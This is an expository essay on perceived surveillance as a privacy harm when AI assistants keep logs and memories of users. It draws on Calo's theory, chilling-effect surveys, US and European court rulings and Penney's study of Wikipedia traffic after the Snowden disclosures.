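# Perceived surveillance as a harm in AI systems that model their users

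## What perceived surveillance means when a system models its users

Perceived surveillance is a person's belief or feeling that someone or something is watching, recording or profiling them, whether or not that is true. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant for a dinner recipe, and the reply mentions that the dish should suit the blood-pressure tablets she wrote about last month. She had meant to ask next about an embarrassing symptom, but she closes the window instead, even though no employee has read her messages and nobody has used them against her. People disagree about whether this kind of self-censorship is a harm in itself, and there is still little evidence on how often it happens.

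*Feeling watched* (Zhang, 2026), a dissertation on how people react to data collection, treats perceived surveillance as a reaction that begins when people observe, or merely assume, that someone is collecting their data. Zhang describes talking with a partner in the street about a streaming service and seeing an advertisement for it on Instagram a few hours later. Zhang then began to type a question into Google about whether the phone was listening.

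The practice behind such feelings is usually called dataveillance. Büchi, Festic and Latzer, in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (2022), define it as the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, retention and analysis of digital traces by states and companies. "Unspecific" means that the collector needs no suspect and no immediate purpose. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech, reading or search because they fear the consequences of being observed. The term does not cover deterring crimes such as burglary.

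### What a provider may hold

The company that runs an assistant, its provider, may hold information about a user in three forms. Logs are stored copies of conversations. Written memory is text that the system saves from one conversation and supplies to the model in later ones, as ChatGPT's memory does. It may be a short note ("takes blood-pressure tablets") or a longer summary. The third form is inferences that exist only while the model runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and patterns in those numbers can correspond to things the user never stated, such as a probable age or level of education. These patterns disappear once the model has produced its reply, but a provider that kept the log can recreate them by running the model on the same text.

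A user model is whatever a system represents about the person using it, so the term covers both written memory and run-time inferences. Logs are the raw material for both. Users notice written memory when a reply mentions an old fact. They learn about logs from a privacy policy or a news story, and they may notice a run-time inference only in the tone or level of an answer. The woman with the tablets reacted to written memory. If she had deleted the note, the log of last month's conversation might well have remained.

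In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), an essay in legal theory, Calo counts inference as a kind of observation because it can feel as intrusive as being stared at, and divides the resulting harms into two categories. Subjective privacy harm is the perception of unwanted observation, with the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that comes with it. Objective privacy harm is the forced or unanticipated use of information about a person against that person, as in identity theft.

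### Watched or not, believing it or not

People can be wrong about whether they are being watched, so there are four combinations of fact and belief. The general examples below come from Calo's essay.

| Is someone watching? | Does the person believe it? | General example | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Citizens who know that the government is monitoring their public activities | A user who knows that the provider stores every chat |
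| No | Yes | A shopper at a till under a dummy camera | A user who thinks an employee is reading along when nobody is |
| Yes | No | A woman whom a hidden Peeping Tom watches and who never finds out | A user who assumes that a stored chat disappears with the window |
| No | No | A person enjoying an hour of solitude | A user who runs a model offline on a private computer |

Perceived surveillance occurs when a person believes that someone is watching, whether or not anyone is. The effect of that belief is easier to isolate when it is false, because actual watching can't explain what the person then does. When the belief is true, the person's behavior is harder to interpret, since a user who knows that a company stores every chat may be reacting sensibly to a real risk. Watching that the person doesn't suspect is not perceived surveillance, though it can still cause objective harm if the watcher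 uses what they saw.

A user can fit more than one row, for example by correctly believing that the provider stores a chat but mistakenly believing that a person reads it.

The best-known form of the idea is Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can always see the guard tower but can never tell whether a guard is watching them. Calo, citing the philosopher Michel Foucault, explains that inmates behave because they believe someone might be watching.

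### From noticing to holding back

Büchi and colleagues set out how a data practice might lead somebody to leave a question unasked. They start from the theory of planned behaviour, a model in social psychology that Icek Ajzen published in 1991. In that theory the immediate cause of an action is the intention to perform it. The intention depends in turn on the person's attitude to the action, on what they take others to expect of them, and on whether they think they can do it. Büchi and colleagues argue that surveillance works mainly on the attitude, in these steps:

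1. A practice becomes noticeable, through news of a data scandal or through daily use, for instance when an advertisement matches an earlier search.
2. The person's sense of being watched rises.
3. The person thinks it more likely that communicating online will have bad consequences for them.
4. Communicating online comes to look like a worse idea, the intention to do it weakens, and the person holds back something lawful.

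Their opening example fits the scheme. In the summer of 2020, the US president suspended the renewal of temporary work visas. A graduate student wrote on Twitter about wanting to comment on the news but keeping quiet for fear of damaging an upcoming visa application. Nobody had threatened the student, who had no way of knowing whether visa officers looked at tweets.

Büchi and colleagues extend the argument from one person to a society. After a scandal, they suppose, people communicate less freely for a while and then mostly return to their habits, but a small part of the loss may be permanent. If B₀ is the level of uninhibited communication at the start, and uᵢ is the part that never comes back after shock i, then the level after n shocks is

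Bₙ = B₀ − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

Shocks in quick succession do more damage because each interrupts the recovery from the one before. Büchi and colleagues cite earlier research for the quick recovery, but their claim that some of the damage is permanent is a conjecture, supported only by loose analogies with emotional arousal and with learning in neurons.

They also report a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users from late 2018 and early 2019. About 45% agreed that they do not always share their opinion online "because such data traces could harm me", and 20% said the same about looking up certain topics. Both statements included the reason, so the figures measure what people believe about their motives, which is weaker evidence than showing that concern about harm affected their behavior.

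### Where the chain can break

A practice that nobody notices has no chilling effect. In *Triggers of a Sense of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Festic and colleagues, 2025), 17 Swiss internet users reported over four weeks every event that made them think of data collection. They reported 276 events, ranging from personalised advertisements to a QR code on a railing. A few participants never mentioned cookie notices, although European law has spread these across the web and all the participants had very probably seen them. The participants were volunteers interested in internet topics, so the average user presumably notices less.

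The chain can also begin with very little evidence. One participant saw an Instagram advertisement for a student discount and concluded, "They know I'm a university student." She did not know how the advertisement had reached her. Odermatt and colleagues stress that people can feel watched without evidence that anyone is watching, relying instead on their own ideas of who collects what.

The middle of the chain has weaker support than the beginning. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, surveyed 898 German-speaking Swiss internet users about searching for information, expressing opinions and disclosing personal facts. For all three activities, people who encountered the subject of data collection more often also reported holding back more. Only for searching did the survey find the full path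 from noticing data collection, through expecting bad consequences, to holding back. Even there, the path accounted for about 15% of the total association (0.025 out of 0.161 in standardised units). For expressing opinions, noticing data collection had no significant association with expecting bad consequences. Daoust-Braun and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who post have their friends and acquaintances in mind as well as companies and the state.

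Asking an assistant a health question is more like searching than posting, so the result for searching is the most relevant of the three, but it is a small correlation from a single survey. Holding back could also lead people to expect trouble, rather than the other way around. The respondents had also just spent six weeks in an experiment on data collection, which may have made them more aware of it.

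Some people feel watched but keep using a service anyway. In interviews, Zhang found users who justified this by minimising the downsides, by sympathising with the company, or by deciding that trying to protect their privacy was futile, an attitude known as privacy cynicism. Zhang then had participants look at Google's advertising profile of them. Those who felt more watched were more inclined to change their settings and also more cynical. A further experiment with invented advertisements had no significant effect on cynicism, perhaps because participants had less at stake.

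Other users keep asking questions but protect themselves. They may open a private browser window or feed the system misleading data, which is called obfuscation. Counting questions would show no chilling effect in any of these people, even though the cynic and the user with the private window have both changed how they deal with the service.

### Three things a person can lose

If the woman in the opening example had asked about her symptom despite feeling uneasy, her loss would have been discomfort, which is close to what Calo means by subjective privacy harm. She closed the window instead, so she did not ask the question and lost whatever the answer was worth to her. She could lose this without feeling any distress, since avoiding a topic can become a habit.

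The remaining loss, of perceived liberty, is harder to see. Perceived liberty is a person's sense of being free to ask, read and say lawful things without suffering for it later. Suppose the woman had no symptom to ask about and went on requesting recipes as before. She might still have learned that anything she typed could resurface later, and stopped seeing the assistant as somewhere she could ask whatever she liked. Her behaviour would be unchanged, but she would feel less free. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Calo cites, connected this loss with the others in 1968 when he argued that people who thought their every word was public might not say things they otherwise would, for fear of disapproval or retaliation.

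The three losses need different measurements. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), asked people how comfortable they felt about searching, sharing opinions and disclosing information online. The answers measure discomfort directly but are only indirect evidence of whether anyone avoided a search. Page-view counts can show a drop in reading but not how the readers felt.

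Not every silence is a loss of this kind, either. Büchi and colleagues describe someone who stops posting about politics after a stranger replies with a strong opposing view. They see no problem with this, because they consider disagreement a proportionate consequence of speaking in public. They object to what people say being automatically collected into profiles, to be used later out of context and without their knowledge.

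### Disclosure or restraint

A provider has two broad remedies for these losses, disclosure and restraint. Disclosure means telling users what the system collects, infers or does, whereas self-disclosure means a user revealing personal facts or feelings. Restraint means limiting what the system infers, stores, uses or mentions about users.

Disclosure can correct a false belief, such as the belief that an employee is reading along. It can also draw attention to a practice. Notices about data policies were among the events that Odermatt and colleagues collected, and Zhang found that people felt more watched the more accurately Google's profile described them. An explanation may also not satisfy someone who wants less data collected. An online shop told one of Odermatt's participants that it needed her exact date of birth to protect minors. She understood the reason but still found the request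 intrusive, since the shop could have just asked whether she was 18.

Restraint has the opposite difficulty, because users cannot see what a system refrains from doing. A provider might delete every log and still have customers who believe that it keeps them. It might also limit only what the assistant mentions. If the reply had left out the blood-pressure tablets, the woman would probably have asked her question, but the note about the tablets would still have been in storage. She would have moved from watching she knew about, in the first row of the table, to watching she did not suspect, in the third. The choice between the remedies therefore depends on which loss a provider is trying to prevent, and on whether a user's peace of mind has any value when it is based on a false belief.

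## Can belief alone be an injury? A dummy camera and the courts

Suppose a manager mounts a dummy camera above the staff lunch table. It has a blinking red light but no lens, and it records nothing. The staff think it is real. They stop grumbling about overtime, and two of them who had been talking about a union now do so only in the car park, or not at all. The manager has learned nothing about anyone and so has nothing to use against them. If the staff have been injured, the injury comes entirely from their belief that they are being recorded.

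Fake cameras have measurable effects. Calo cites a 2009 study by Thomas van Rompay and colleagues, in which shoppers buying awkward products felt more uncomfortable when a dummy camera pointed at the till. The study found discomfort among shoppers, so it doesn't show that a fake camera would keep people from speaking at work.

### Fear of a blow and fear of being watched

Calo counts perceived surveillance as a harm because merely believing that somebody is watching can cause the embarrassment, inhibition and loss of solitude that people dislike about being watched. The harm can therefore occur even when nobody is watching.

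The law has long treated one kind of belief as an injury. Battery is unwanted physical contact, whereas assault is the apprehension of such contact, so a victim can sue for assault even if the blow never lands. Pointing an unloaded gun at somebody who thinks it is loaded can be an assault, which is the closest parallel to the dummy camera. Calo argues that subjective privacy harm relates to objective privacy harm as assault does to battery. People often fear being watched because of what the watcher might do with the information, and that fear is an injury distinct from the misuse.

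The dummy camera only partly resembles assault. In the standard summary of American tort law that Calo cites, assault requires an act intended to cause a harmful contact or the fear of one, and the contact must seem imminent. A person who flinches at a shadow has no claim, because nobody intended to frighten them. The manager did intend the staff to believe in the camera, but they fear a disciplinary meeting next month, which is not imminent. The analogy establishes that apprehension can be an injury, but doesn't settle which apprehensions the law should recognise. Calo also concedes that some reactions, such as embarrassment at being seen naked, seem to be reflexes rather than forecasts of misuse.

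American courts have occasionally compensated people for this sort of distress or let a claim for it proceed. In *De May v. Roberts* (1881), a doctor brought an untrained acquaintance to a birth, and the mother took the man for a medical assistant. She did not object at the time, but the court let her recover damages after she learned who he was. In *Reeves v. Equifax* (2010), a federal trial court refused to throw out a claim for the distress of knowing that a credit report remained uncorrected. Neither case rests on belief alone, because a stranger really was present at the birth and the credit report allegedly contained an error.

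Calo suggests grading subjective harm by roughly multiplying how strongly a person dislikes the observation by how much of it they perceive. People mind a camera on a public street only a little, perhaps two out of ten, but if cameras cover every street and somebody stores the footage, the total harm could reach eight. These numbers are illustrative, and Calo allows that a very high value of either quantity may be enough on its own, as with the single stranger in *De May*. Because this scheme counts perceived observation, a convincing dummy camera does as much subjective harm as a real one.

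Calo argues that someone can suffer a privacy harm even if nobody has violated their privacy. Many people would object, but Calo replies that other kinds of harm also occur without a violation. A man who starts a fight and gets his nose broken has been harmed, even though the other man only defended himself. So has a person hit by a falling branch. Calo accepts the consequence that paranoia, hallucination and the guilt of someone who thinks God is watching can all be privacy harms with no violator. The sufferers may have nobody to sue, but their harms can still be studied, as earthquakes are.

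To that extent, the reply seems right about what harm is. It is less useful to the staff in the lunch room, who presumably want to know whether the manager wronged them as well as whether they are worse off.

### Three accounts of what is wrong

One account locates the wrong in the staff's distress, and another in the lawful acts they give up. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets could be harmed in both ways. Colleagues who might have joined the lunch-room talk about the union may also lose something. In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the law professors Citron and Solove class chilling effects as harms to autonomy rather than psychological harms. They also count a loss to society, which hears a narrower range of views.

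The remaining account comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Philosophers in this tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that someone never does. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do much as he likes but could change his mind at any time. The historian Quentin Skinner applied the idea to surveillance in a 2013 interview. He argued that secretly reading someone's emails violates their privacy, but that the mere power to read them already takes away liberty, because it leaves people at the mercy of whoever holds it.

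The US Supreme Court came close to this language in the *Keith* case of 1972, on wiretapping without a warrant. In a passage that Calo quotes, the justices wrote that lawful dissent must not come at the price of a "dread of subjection to an unchecked surveillance power". The phrase joins a feeling, dread, to a fact about who holds power. Distress and power can come apart, as these three cases show:

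| Case | Distress | Lost lawful acts | Unchecked power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dummy camera that the staff believe in | A harm to anyone who feels uneasy | A harm to anyone who keeps quiet | No harm from the device, though the manager's freedom to install a real one may be a harm |
| A secret camera that nobody suspects | No harm unless somebody discovers it | No harm, since nobody holds back | A harm from the first day |
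| A baseless fear that the smoke alarm contains a microphone | A harm | A harm if the person keeps quiet | No harm, if nobody has the power to listen |

The staff feel less free under the dummy camera even though the manager learns nothing from it, whereas the secret camera lets the manager watch them without changing how free they feel. A republican would add that if the manager could replace the dummy with a working camera without asking anyone, the staff were already unfree before the dummy went up, and it only made them notice.

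Calo's account implies that a hidden Peeping Tom does no privacy harm until somebody finds out, which makes the secret camera an awkward case. Calo defends this position by imagining an inventor who builds a telescope that can show the private lives of beings in another dimension, whom she can never affect. Calo feels no concern for those beings, although the inventor sees as much as any peeper, and suggests that people who recoil at the hidden peeper are imagining the moment of discovery. But the example works because the inventor has no power over those she watches, whereas a manager with a secret camera can dismiss people. The telescope therefore gives a republican no reason to stop regarding the secret camera as a wrong.

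In a related argument about power, which Calo discusses, Solove compares modern record-keeping to Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero faces a prosecution that he cannot understand or contest. Calo agrees that such imbalances of power matter but classes them as a separate, "architectural" harm to trust and social cohesion, which privacy harms help to produce. The dispute is partly about labels, but it also has substance, because a false belief alone can injure people only by distressing them or deterring them from acting. Someone concerned only with unchecked power has reason to object to the secret camera, but to the dummy only if it helps to keep the staff obedient.

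### Unfounded fears, free choices and comforting lies

An employer might fairly object to being held responsible for the fears of its most suspicious employee. Under Calo's distinction between harm and violation, whether a fear is reasonable affects whether anyone should be liable for it, but has much less bearing on whether it hurts. Even as a test for blame, reasonableness needs care. An employee whose visa depends on the job has more to fear from a camera than the manager's nephew does, so the same caution may be sensible in one and excessive in the other. Citron and Solove cite a similar point from the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, that for less privileged people surveillance can attach a risk of bodily harm to every personal choice. Standards of reasonableness also change over time. Once most people are used to cameras in lunch rooms, a test based on how an ordinary person would react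 will protect fewer of those who still mind.

The two employees chose to drop the subject of the union because of false information the manager had supplied. Similarly, a driver who turns back at a fake "bridge closed" sign makes a choice, but whoever put up the sign still caused the lost hour. The objection that nobody forced the employees is stronger when nobody has misled them. If an employee decides without any prompting that the smoke alarm is listening, the lost conversations are just as real, but nobody else has caused them. The objection also has some force against drastic precautions, such as resigning over a blinking light, where the employee gives up far more than the apparent threat required.

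A harder problem is that if the harm lies in the belief, a lie could cure it. The manager could hide a working camera and put up a notice that the room has none. On the distress account alone, the notice would be an improvement, because the staff would relax and talk freely about the union.

Part of the answer is that the reassurance may not last, since the mother in *De May* also felt at ease until she learned the truth. The lie also removes a protection, because staff who suspected the camera would have kept the union talk out of its range. Once reassured, they give the manager material that can be used to harm them objectively. On the republican account, the lie makes things worse because people cannot contest a power they do not know about.

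Calo finds the same problem with laws that require companies to tell customers about data breaches. A letter about a breach creates apprehension where there was none, so a theory that counts apprehension as harm seems to imply that the letters do more harm than good. Calo accepts that such laws can directly cause subjective harm. They are still worth having, because they discourage careless handling of data and let people protect themselves against identity theft. Some subjective harm is therefore worth causing, which is a reason not to treat perceived surveillance as the only thing to minimise, and Calo never proposes to.

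If the manager admits that the dummy camera is plastic and the staff believe it, the harm ends, and there are no recordings to limit or delete. With a working camera, only limiting what it records or how the recordings are used would remove the staff's reason for unease.

### Who answers for a false belief

The manager's case is easy because the dummy camera was meant to make people believe they were being watched. Someone who threatens a person with an unloaded gun also means to create a false belief. That intent justifies holding the manager responsible, even though the manager obtained no information. At the other extreme, when the belief arises from illness or coincidence, Calo finds that the person is harmed but no one is to blame.

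Most real cases fall somewhere between. For example, a previous tenant may have left the dead camera behind. The new manager did not install it but chooses to leave it up, knowing that the staff lower their voices under it and finding the quiet convenient. A sensible rule would hold people responsible for a false belief when something under their control produces it, they know or ought to know that it does, and they could easily correct it. Under that rule, the new manager should take the camera down or explain it. An employer whose smoke alarm worries one person owes that person an honest answer, but not compensation.

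The rule covers only false beliefs. When the camera works, the staff are right to think that somebody may be watching, and the manager cannot defend the camera by calling their fear subjective. The question is then whether the watching is justified. The four best-known rulings on the subject all concern this situation, because in each the state was running a real data collection programme or had legislated for one.

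### The American cases

*Laird v. Tatum*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1972, concerned an Army surveillance programme that began after federal troops went into Detroit during the riots of 1967. Army Intelligence gathered information about public activities that might lead to disorder. Most of it came from newspapers and other publications, but agents also attended public meetings and noted the organisers, the speakers and the size of the audience. The Army stored the reports in a computer at Fort Holabird in Maryland and circulated them to major posts around the country. A group of citizens sued, complaining that the existence of the system discouraged them and others from exercising their right to free speech. They did not complain of any specific action against them.

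The justices held, five to four, that the case did not belong in federal court. The majority accepted that the government can violate the Constitution by deterring speech without banning it. In the Court's earlier decisions, though, the government had used compulsion. Arizona had refused a woman admission to the bar because she would not answer a question about organisations she had belonged to. The Post Office had required people to request certain political mail in writing. In *Laird* the only deterrent was knowing that an agency was collecting information and fearing what it might do later. The majority wrote that a subjective chill could not replace "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

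The plaintiffs weakened their own case. Their lawyer told the trial judge that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves but represented millions of less courageous Americans. When the judge asked what exactly caused the chill, the lawyer at one point spoke of the Army rounding up troublemakers in some future disorder, and at another said the problem was that nobody was quite sure what the Army had in mind. The second answer fairly describes how uncertainty silences people, but it gave the court nothing specific to examine.

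The majority mainly worried that if people could sue just because they disapproved of a programme and said they felt deterred by it, the courts would become permanent supervisors of the executive, a task the majority assigned to Congress. Congress had held hearings, and the Army had cut the programme back and destroyed the computer records, except for one copy kept for the litigation. The majority said it took no view on whether the programme was proper. *Laird* is therefore a ruling about who may sue, and it leaves open whether a chill is a harm in the ordinary sense.

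Justice William Douglas, in dissent, objected mainly that no law allowed the Army to watch civilians at all. He also cited allegations that undercover agents had infiltrated groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, but he hardly discussed feelings. His main objection is close to the republican complaint. If the wrong is an unauthorised power, it makes little difference whether the plaintiffs were timid or brave.

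The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) were lawyers, journalists and activists whose contacts abroad were likely to interest the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence. They had spent time and money travelling to meet these people in person so that their conversations would stay confidential. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not proved that the NSA was intercepting their communications or that interception was "certainly impending". The majority applied a legal version of the self-infliction objection, holding that the plaintiffs could not create a right to sue by paying for precautions against a danger that did not meet that standard.

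Citron and Solove find a cruel irony in the *Clapper* decision. The plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA was watching them because the government, which knew whether it was, kept the details of the programme secret. Demanding proof is reasonable when both sides have access to the facts, but in *Clapper* only the defendant did. A few months after the ruling, an NSA contractor disclosed much of the agency's surveillance to the public, and researchers then looked for changes in what people read and searched for online.

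### The European cases

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different starting point in its census judgment of December 1983. The government had planned a compulsory census, and the law also let officials use the answers to correct local population registers. The judges reasoned that people who are unsure whether someone is keeping a record of their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention. Someone who expects the authorities to register attendance at a political meeting may stay away. The court saw this as harming democracy as well as the individual, because a free society depends on citizens who are willing to take part.

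The court derived from this a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people should in principle decide how others disclose and use their personal data. The judges did not require evidence that any particular person had stayed away from a meeting. They upheld most of the census but struck down, among other things, the rule that let officials correct the registers with census answers, so that answers given for statistics would be used only for statistics. The remedy mainly restricted the state's use of data, but it also included duties to inform people.

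In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The records did not include the content of messages. The court held that keeping them interfered with privacy whether or not anybody had been inconvenienced. It added that storing and later using the data without telling the people concerned was likely to make them feel that their private lives were under constant surveillance. The court struck down the directive, largely because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime, and set too few limits on access.

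The American and European cases do differ, but less than they appear to, because the courts were answering different questions. The US Supreme Court was deciding who may bring a lawsuit, while the European judges were deciding whether a law was justified. Neither European court held that a feeling of being watched is enough on its own. In the Luxembourg case, the interference was the keeping of records, and the feeling of being watched helped to show how serious it was. None of the four rulings is about a dummy camera, so none settles whether a false belief can be a legal injury. The European judgments do support the more limited claim that once someone is actually collecting data, a court may consider the likely effect on people's minds without requiring a witness who was deterred from speaking.

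### Criticism of *Laird* and *Clapper*, and a ruling of 2026

Citron and Solove think that American courts block justified claims by requiring proof of harm. They define harms broadly, as injuries, setbacks, losses or impairments to well-being that leave people or society worse off. Many privacy harms are small for each person but affect millions of people, so a judge who looks at one plaintiff at a time sees almost no harm. They also argue that proof of harm is often irrelevant. If the purpose of a lawsuit is to make companies obey the law, courts should ask whether the company broke it.

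The Supreme Court moved the other way in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as potential terrorists, but only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could sue, because only their reports had gone to businesses. Lower federal courts have similarly rejected claims that a company merely kept data too long or without consent, including one over biometric data that Google had stored. Someone whose only complaint was that an AI provider had kept a chat it should have deleted might well face the same difficulty.

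Citron and Solove are persuasive about *Clapper*, where the plaintiffs had no way to meet the standard of proof. *Laird* is harder for them because a claim to feel chilled is easy to make and hard to check. A court that accepted every such claim could not tell a frightened citizen from one who simply dislikes a policy. Courts need some test, and a recent decision suggests what it might look like.

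New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres in the state, for the names of donors, among other things. The lower courts dismissed the group's challenge because no court had yet forced it to hand anything over. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. According to *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the justices relied on older decisions holding that official demands for donor information inevitably deter people from associating, even if only officials would see the names. First Choice had also filed statements that the subpoena made donors less likely to give.

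A summary by the Iowa Legislature reports that the Court compared the unenforced subpoena to a sword of Damocles, which does harm through the threat alone. Alliance Defending Freedom, a legal group that backed First Choice, quotes the opinion as finding that an official demand is enough "to discourage reasonable individuals from associating with a group". The test is how a reasonable donor would respond to a specific official act, which excludes baseless fears without requiring proof that what donors fear has happened.

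The decision probably leaves the result in *Laird* standing. A subpoena is a legal demand addressed to a named organisation, and the Court in *Laird* distinguished compulsion from mere information gathering. Someone who knows only that a database exists faces no such demand. But the justices have now agreed that other people's reluctance to do something lawful can be a present injury, even before the state has obtained any names.

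### What people report as harm

Courts see only the people who sue. For *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), Chapman, Smith and colleagues recruited ordinary American internet users through an online survey platform in January 2025, showed them definitions of 16 kinds of privacy incident, and asked which ones they had experienced. Participants then described up to three of these incidents in their own words, including how each had caused discomfort or harm. Two researchers sorted the resulting 369 accounts, from 151 people, into the types of harm that Citron and Solove had proposed, and added new types for accounts that did not fit.

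The most common harm was a loss of psychological safety, one of the additions, which appeared in 185 accounts (50%). Economic harm appeared in two accounts and physical harm in one. Chapman and colleagues conclude that most of the reported harms are based on fear and lost safety, not on anything tangible. The 50% figure slightly overstates how many accounts involved fear, because the category also includes 36 accounts of "missing out", such as time spent changing passwords or a sense of exploitation. Between 40% and 49% of the accounts involved fear, paranoia or a general feeling of being unsafe, depending on how much the groups overlap.

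Much of this fear was well founded. Some participants had a stalker, and others had learned that hackers held their social security numbers. The closest match to perceived surveillance is a smaller group of accounts, about 13%, in which people felt that their devices were tracking or listening to them. Chapman and colleagues think that those who believed their phones were listening were probably wrong about how the tracking works, but they still count the feeling as a harm, much as Calo would. One participant felt watched only after finding accurate information about what Meta, the owner of Facebook, was collecting.

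The survey is better evidence that people experience fear as harm than of how common such harm is. The sample was small and not nationally representative, and asking how an incident caused discomfort or harm prompts people to name some. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that they probably count more experiences as harm than scholars in other fields would. The results also fit the court cases poorly in one respect, because all four rulings concern governments, whereas participants blamed companies for about half of the incidents and the government for only one.

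Only 15 accounts (4%) mentioned a chilling effect. Chapman and colleagues give the example of someone who more or less stopped posting on Facebook after a former friend publicly identified them as the author of a controversial post. That person was reacting to other people rather than to data collection. The low figure may mean that fear seldom changes what people do, but it may equally reflect the method, since someone who quietly decided not to look something up has no incident to report.

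## Wikipedia and Google traffic after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The first stories described how the agency collected telephone records and, through a programme called PRISM, obtained data from large American internet companies. These programmes were already running, but many internet users had not suspected that they were being watched. Because the disclosures mainly changed what people believed, while the surveillance itself stayed much the same, researchers could look for the effect of the belief.

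Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, cites a 2014 Pew survey in which 87% of US adults had heard at least a little about the government collecting data on calls, emails and other online communications. Changes in behaviour are harder to measure with surveys. In October 2013, 16% of 520 American writers told the writers' organisation PEN that they had avoided searches or websites on topics that might look controversial or suspicious. But Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a survey in which 77.2% of Muslim Americans said they knew no other Muslims who had changed their internet use to avoid scrutiny, and suggests that some respondents were unwilling to report such changes over the telephone. Search records can reveal what people do not tell pollsters, as Moon and Barlev (2026) argue in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, and so can counts of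 page views.

### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics after the disclosures. Penney chose the topics from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, matching the words under "terrorism" with articles of the same or a similar name. A few words, such as "plot" and "homegrown", had no suitable article. That left 48 articles, which readers opened about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. The method relies on the list covering the kind of topic a nervous reader might avoid, but not on readers knowing about the list.

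The articles include "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "jihad", but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "nationalism". Penney had 415 people, recruited online, rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62, below the middle of the scale. Improvised explosive devices scored 3.46 and Nigeria 2.07. Many of the articles were therefore only mildly sensitive, which should make a chilling effect harder to find.

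### How an interrupted time series works

Penney analysed the monthly totals as an interrupted time series, a method for estimating the effect of an event that happens to everybody at once. Nobody could give the news to some readers and keep it from others, as in a randomised experiment, so the method compares what happened with a projection of the earlier trend:

1. Count the same thing at regular intervals, before and after the event.
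2. Fit a straight line to the counts from before the event.
3. Extend that line past the event, as an estimate of what would have happened without it.
4. Measure how far the later counts depart from the extended line, both at once and over time.

A single regression equation does all of this:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + εₜ

Yₜ is the number of views in month t, and β₀ is the level at the start. "Time" numbers the months, so β₁ is the monthly growth before the event. "Intervention" is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the sudden change in level. "Postslope" is 0 before the event and 1, 2, 3 and so on in the months after it, so β₃ is the change in monthly growth. Monthly growth after the event is therefore β₁ + β₃. εₜ is the difference between the actual number of views and the value on the fitted line.

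Suppose an article starts at 1,000 views and gains 10 a month, and an event happens between months 10 and 11.

| | Month 10 | Month 11 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1,100 | 1,110 | 1,200 |
| Change of level only (β₂ = −200) | 1,100 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Change of slope only (β₃ = −30) | 1,100 | 1,080 | 900 |

In the second row, some readers leave at once and stay away, but the article still gains 10 views a month. In the third row, hardly anyone leaves at first, but the article now loses 20 views a month (10 − 30) and ends up with fewer views. Comparing the averages before and after the event would obscure this difference. In the second row, the average falls about 9%, from 1,055 to 955, although the article has 18% fewer views in month 11 than it would have had without the event. The average understates the drop because the article was growing both before and after it.

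### What 20% and "nearly 30%" measure

News reports gave different figures for the Wikipedia study. Common Dreams (2016) gave 20%, while other outlets wrote of nearly 30%. Penney's paper contains several percentages, which answer different questions:

| Fall in views | What it compares | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | Average monthly views before and after June 2013 | All 48 |
| 34% | Sudden drop in June 2013, against the level in May | All 48 |
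| 24% | The same sudden drop | 47, without "Hamas" |
| 26% | The same sudden drop | The 30 most sensitive |
| 15% | The same sudden drop | All of English Wikipedia |

The press figure of 20% probably comes from the difference between averages, which the paper gives as 19.5%. It could also come from an earlier draft. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* quotes that draft, which put the sudden drop at 20% without the Hamas article. "Nearly 30%" appears to describe the sudden drop, not the difference between averages.

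The Hamas article strongly affects the results because its traffic surged during two wars between Israel and Hamas. It normally drew about 72,000 views a month, but drew 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014. With the article included, the 48 articles show a large immediate drop in views but no statistically significant change in trend. Without it, the drop is smaller but the trend reverses, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. Penney was right to report both versions, since traffic from a single war can otherwise determine the result. The July 2014 surge also suggests that fear of surveillance is weak compared with curiosity about a major news story. Alternatively, as Penney suggests, the war may have attracted unusual readers who worried less about being watched.

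### Comparison articles

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in June 2013. To account for this general decline, Penney subtracts it from the drop of just under 25% in views of terrorism-related articles. This leaves 10 percentage points, a more cautious figure than any in the headlines, which Penney attributes to something specific to the sensitive articles.

The paper also compares the 30 most sensitive articles with three other groups. One, made up of 34 articles on infrastructure such as "Bridge" and "Airport", lost only 2% of its views in June. Another, the 26 most popular articles, such as "Facebook" and "Breaking Bad", showed no significant change. Neither group's trend changed significantly, whereas the sensitive articles went from gaining about 26,000 views a month to losing about 12,000.

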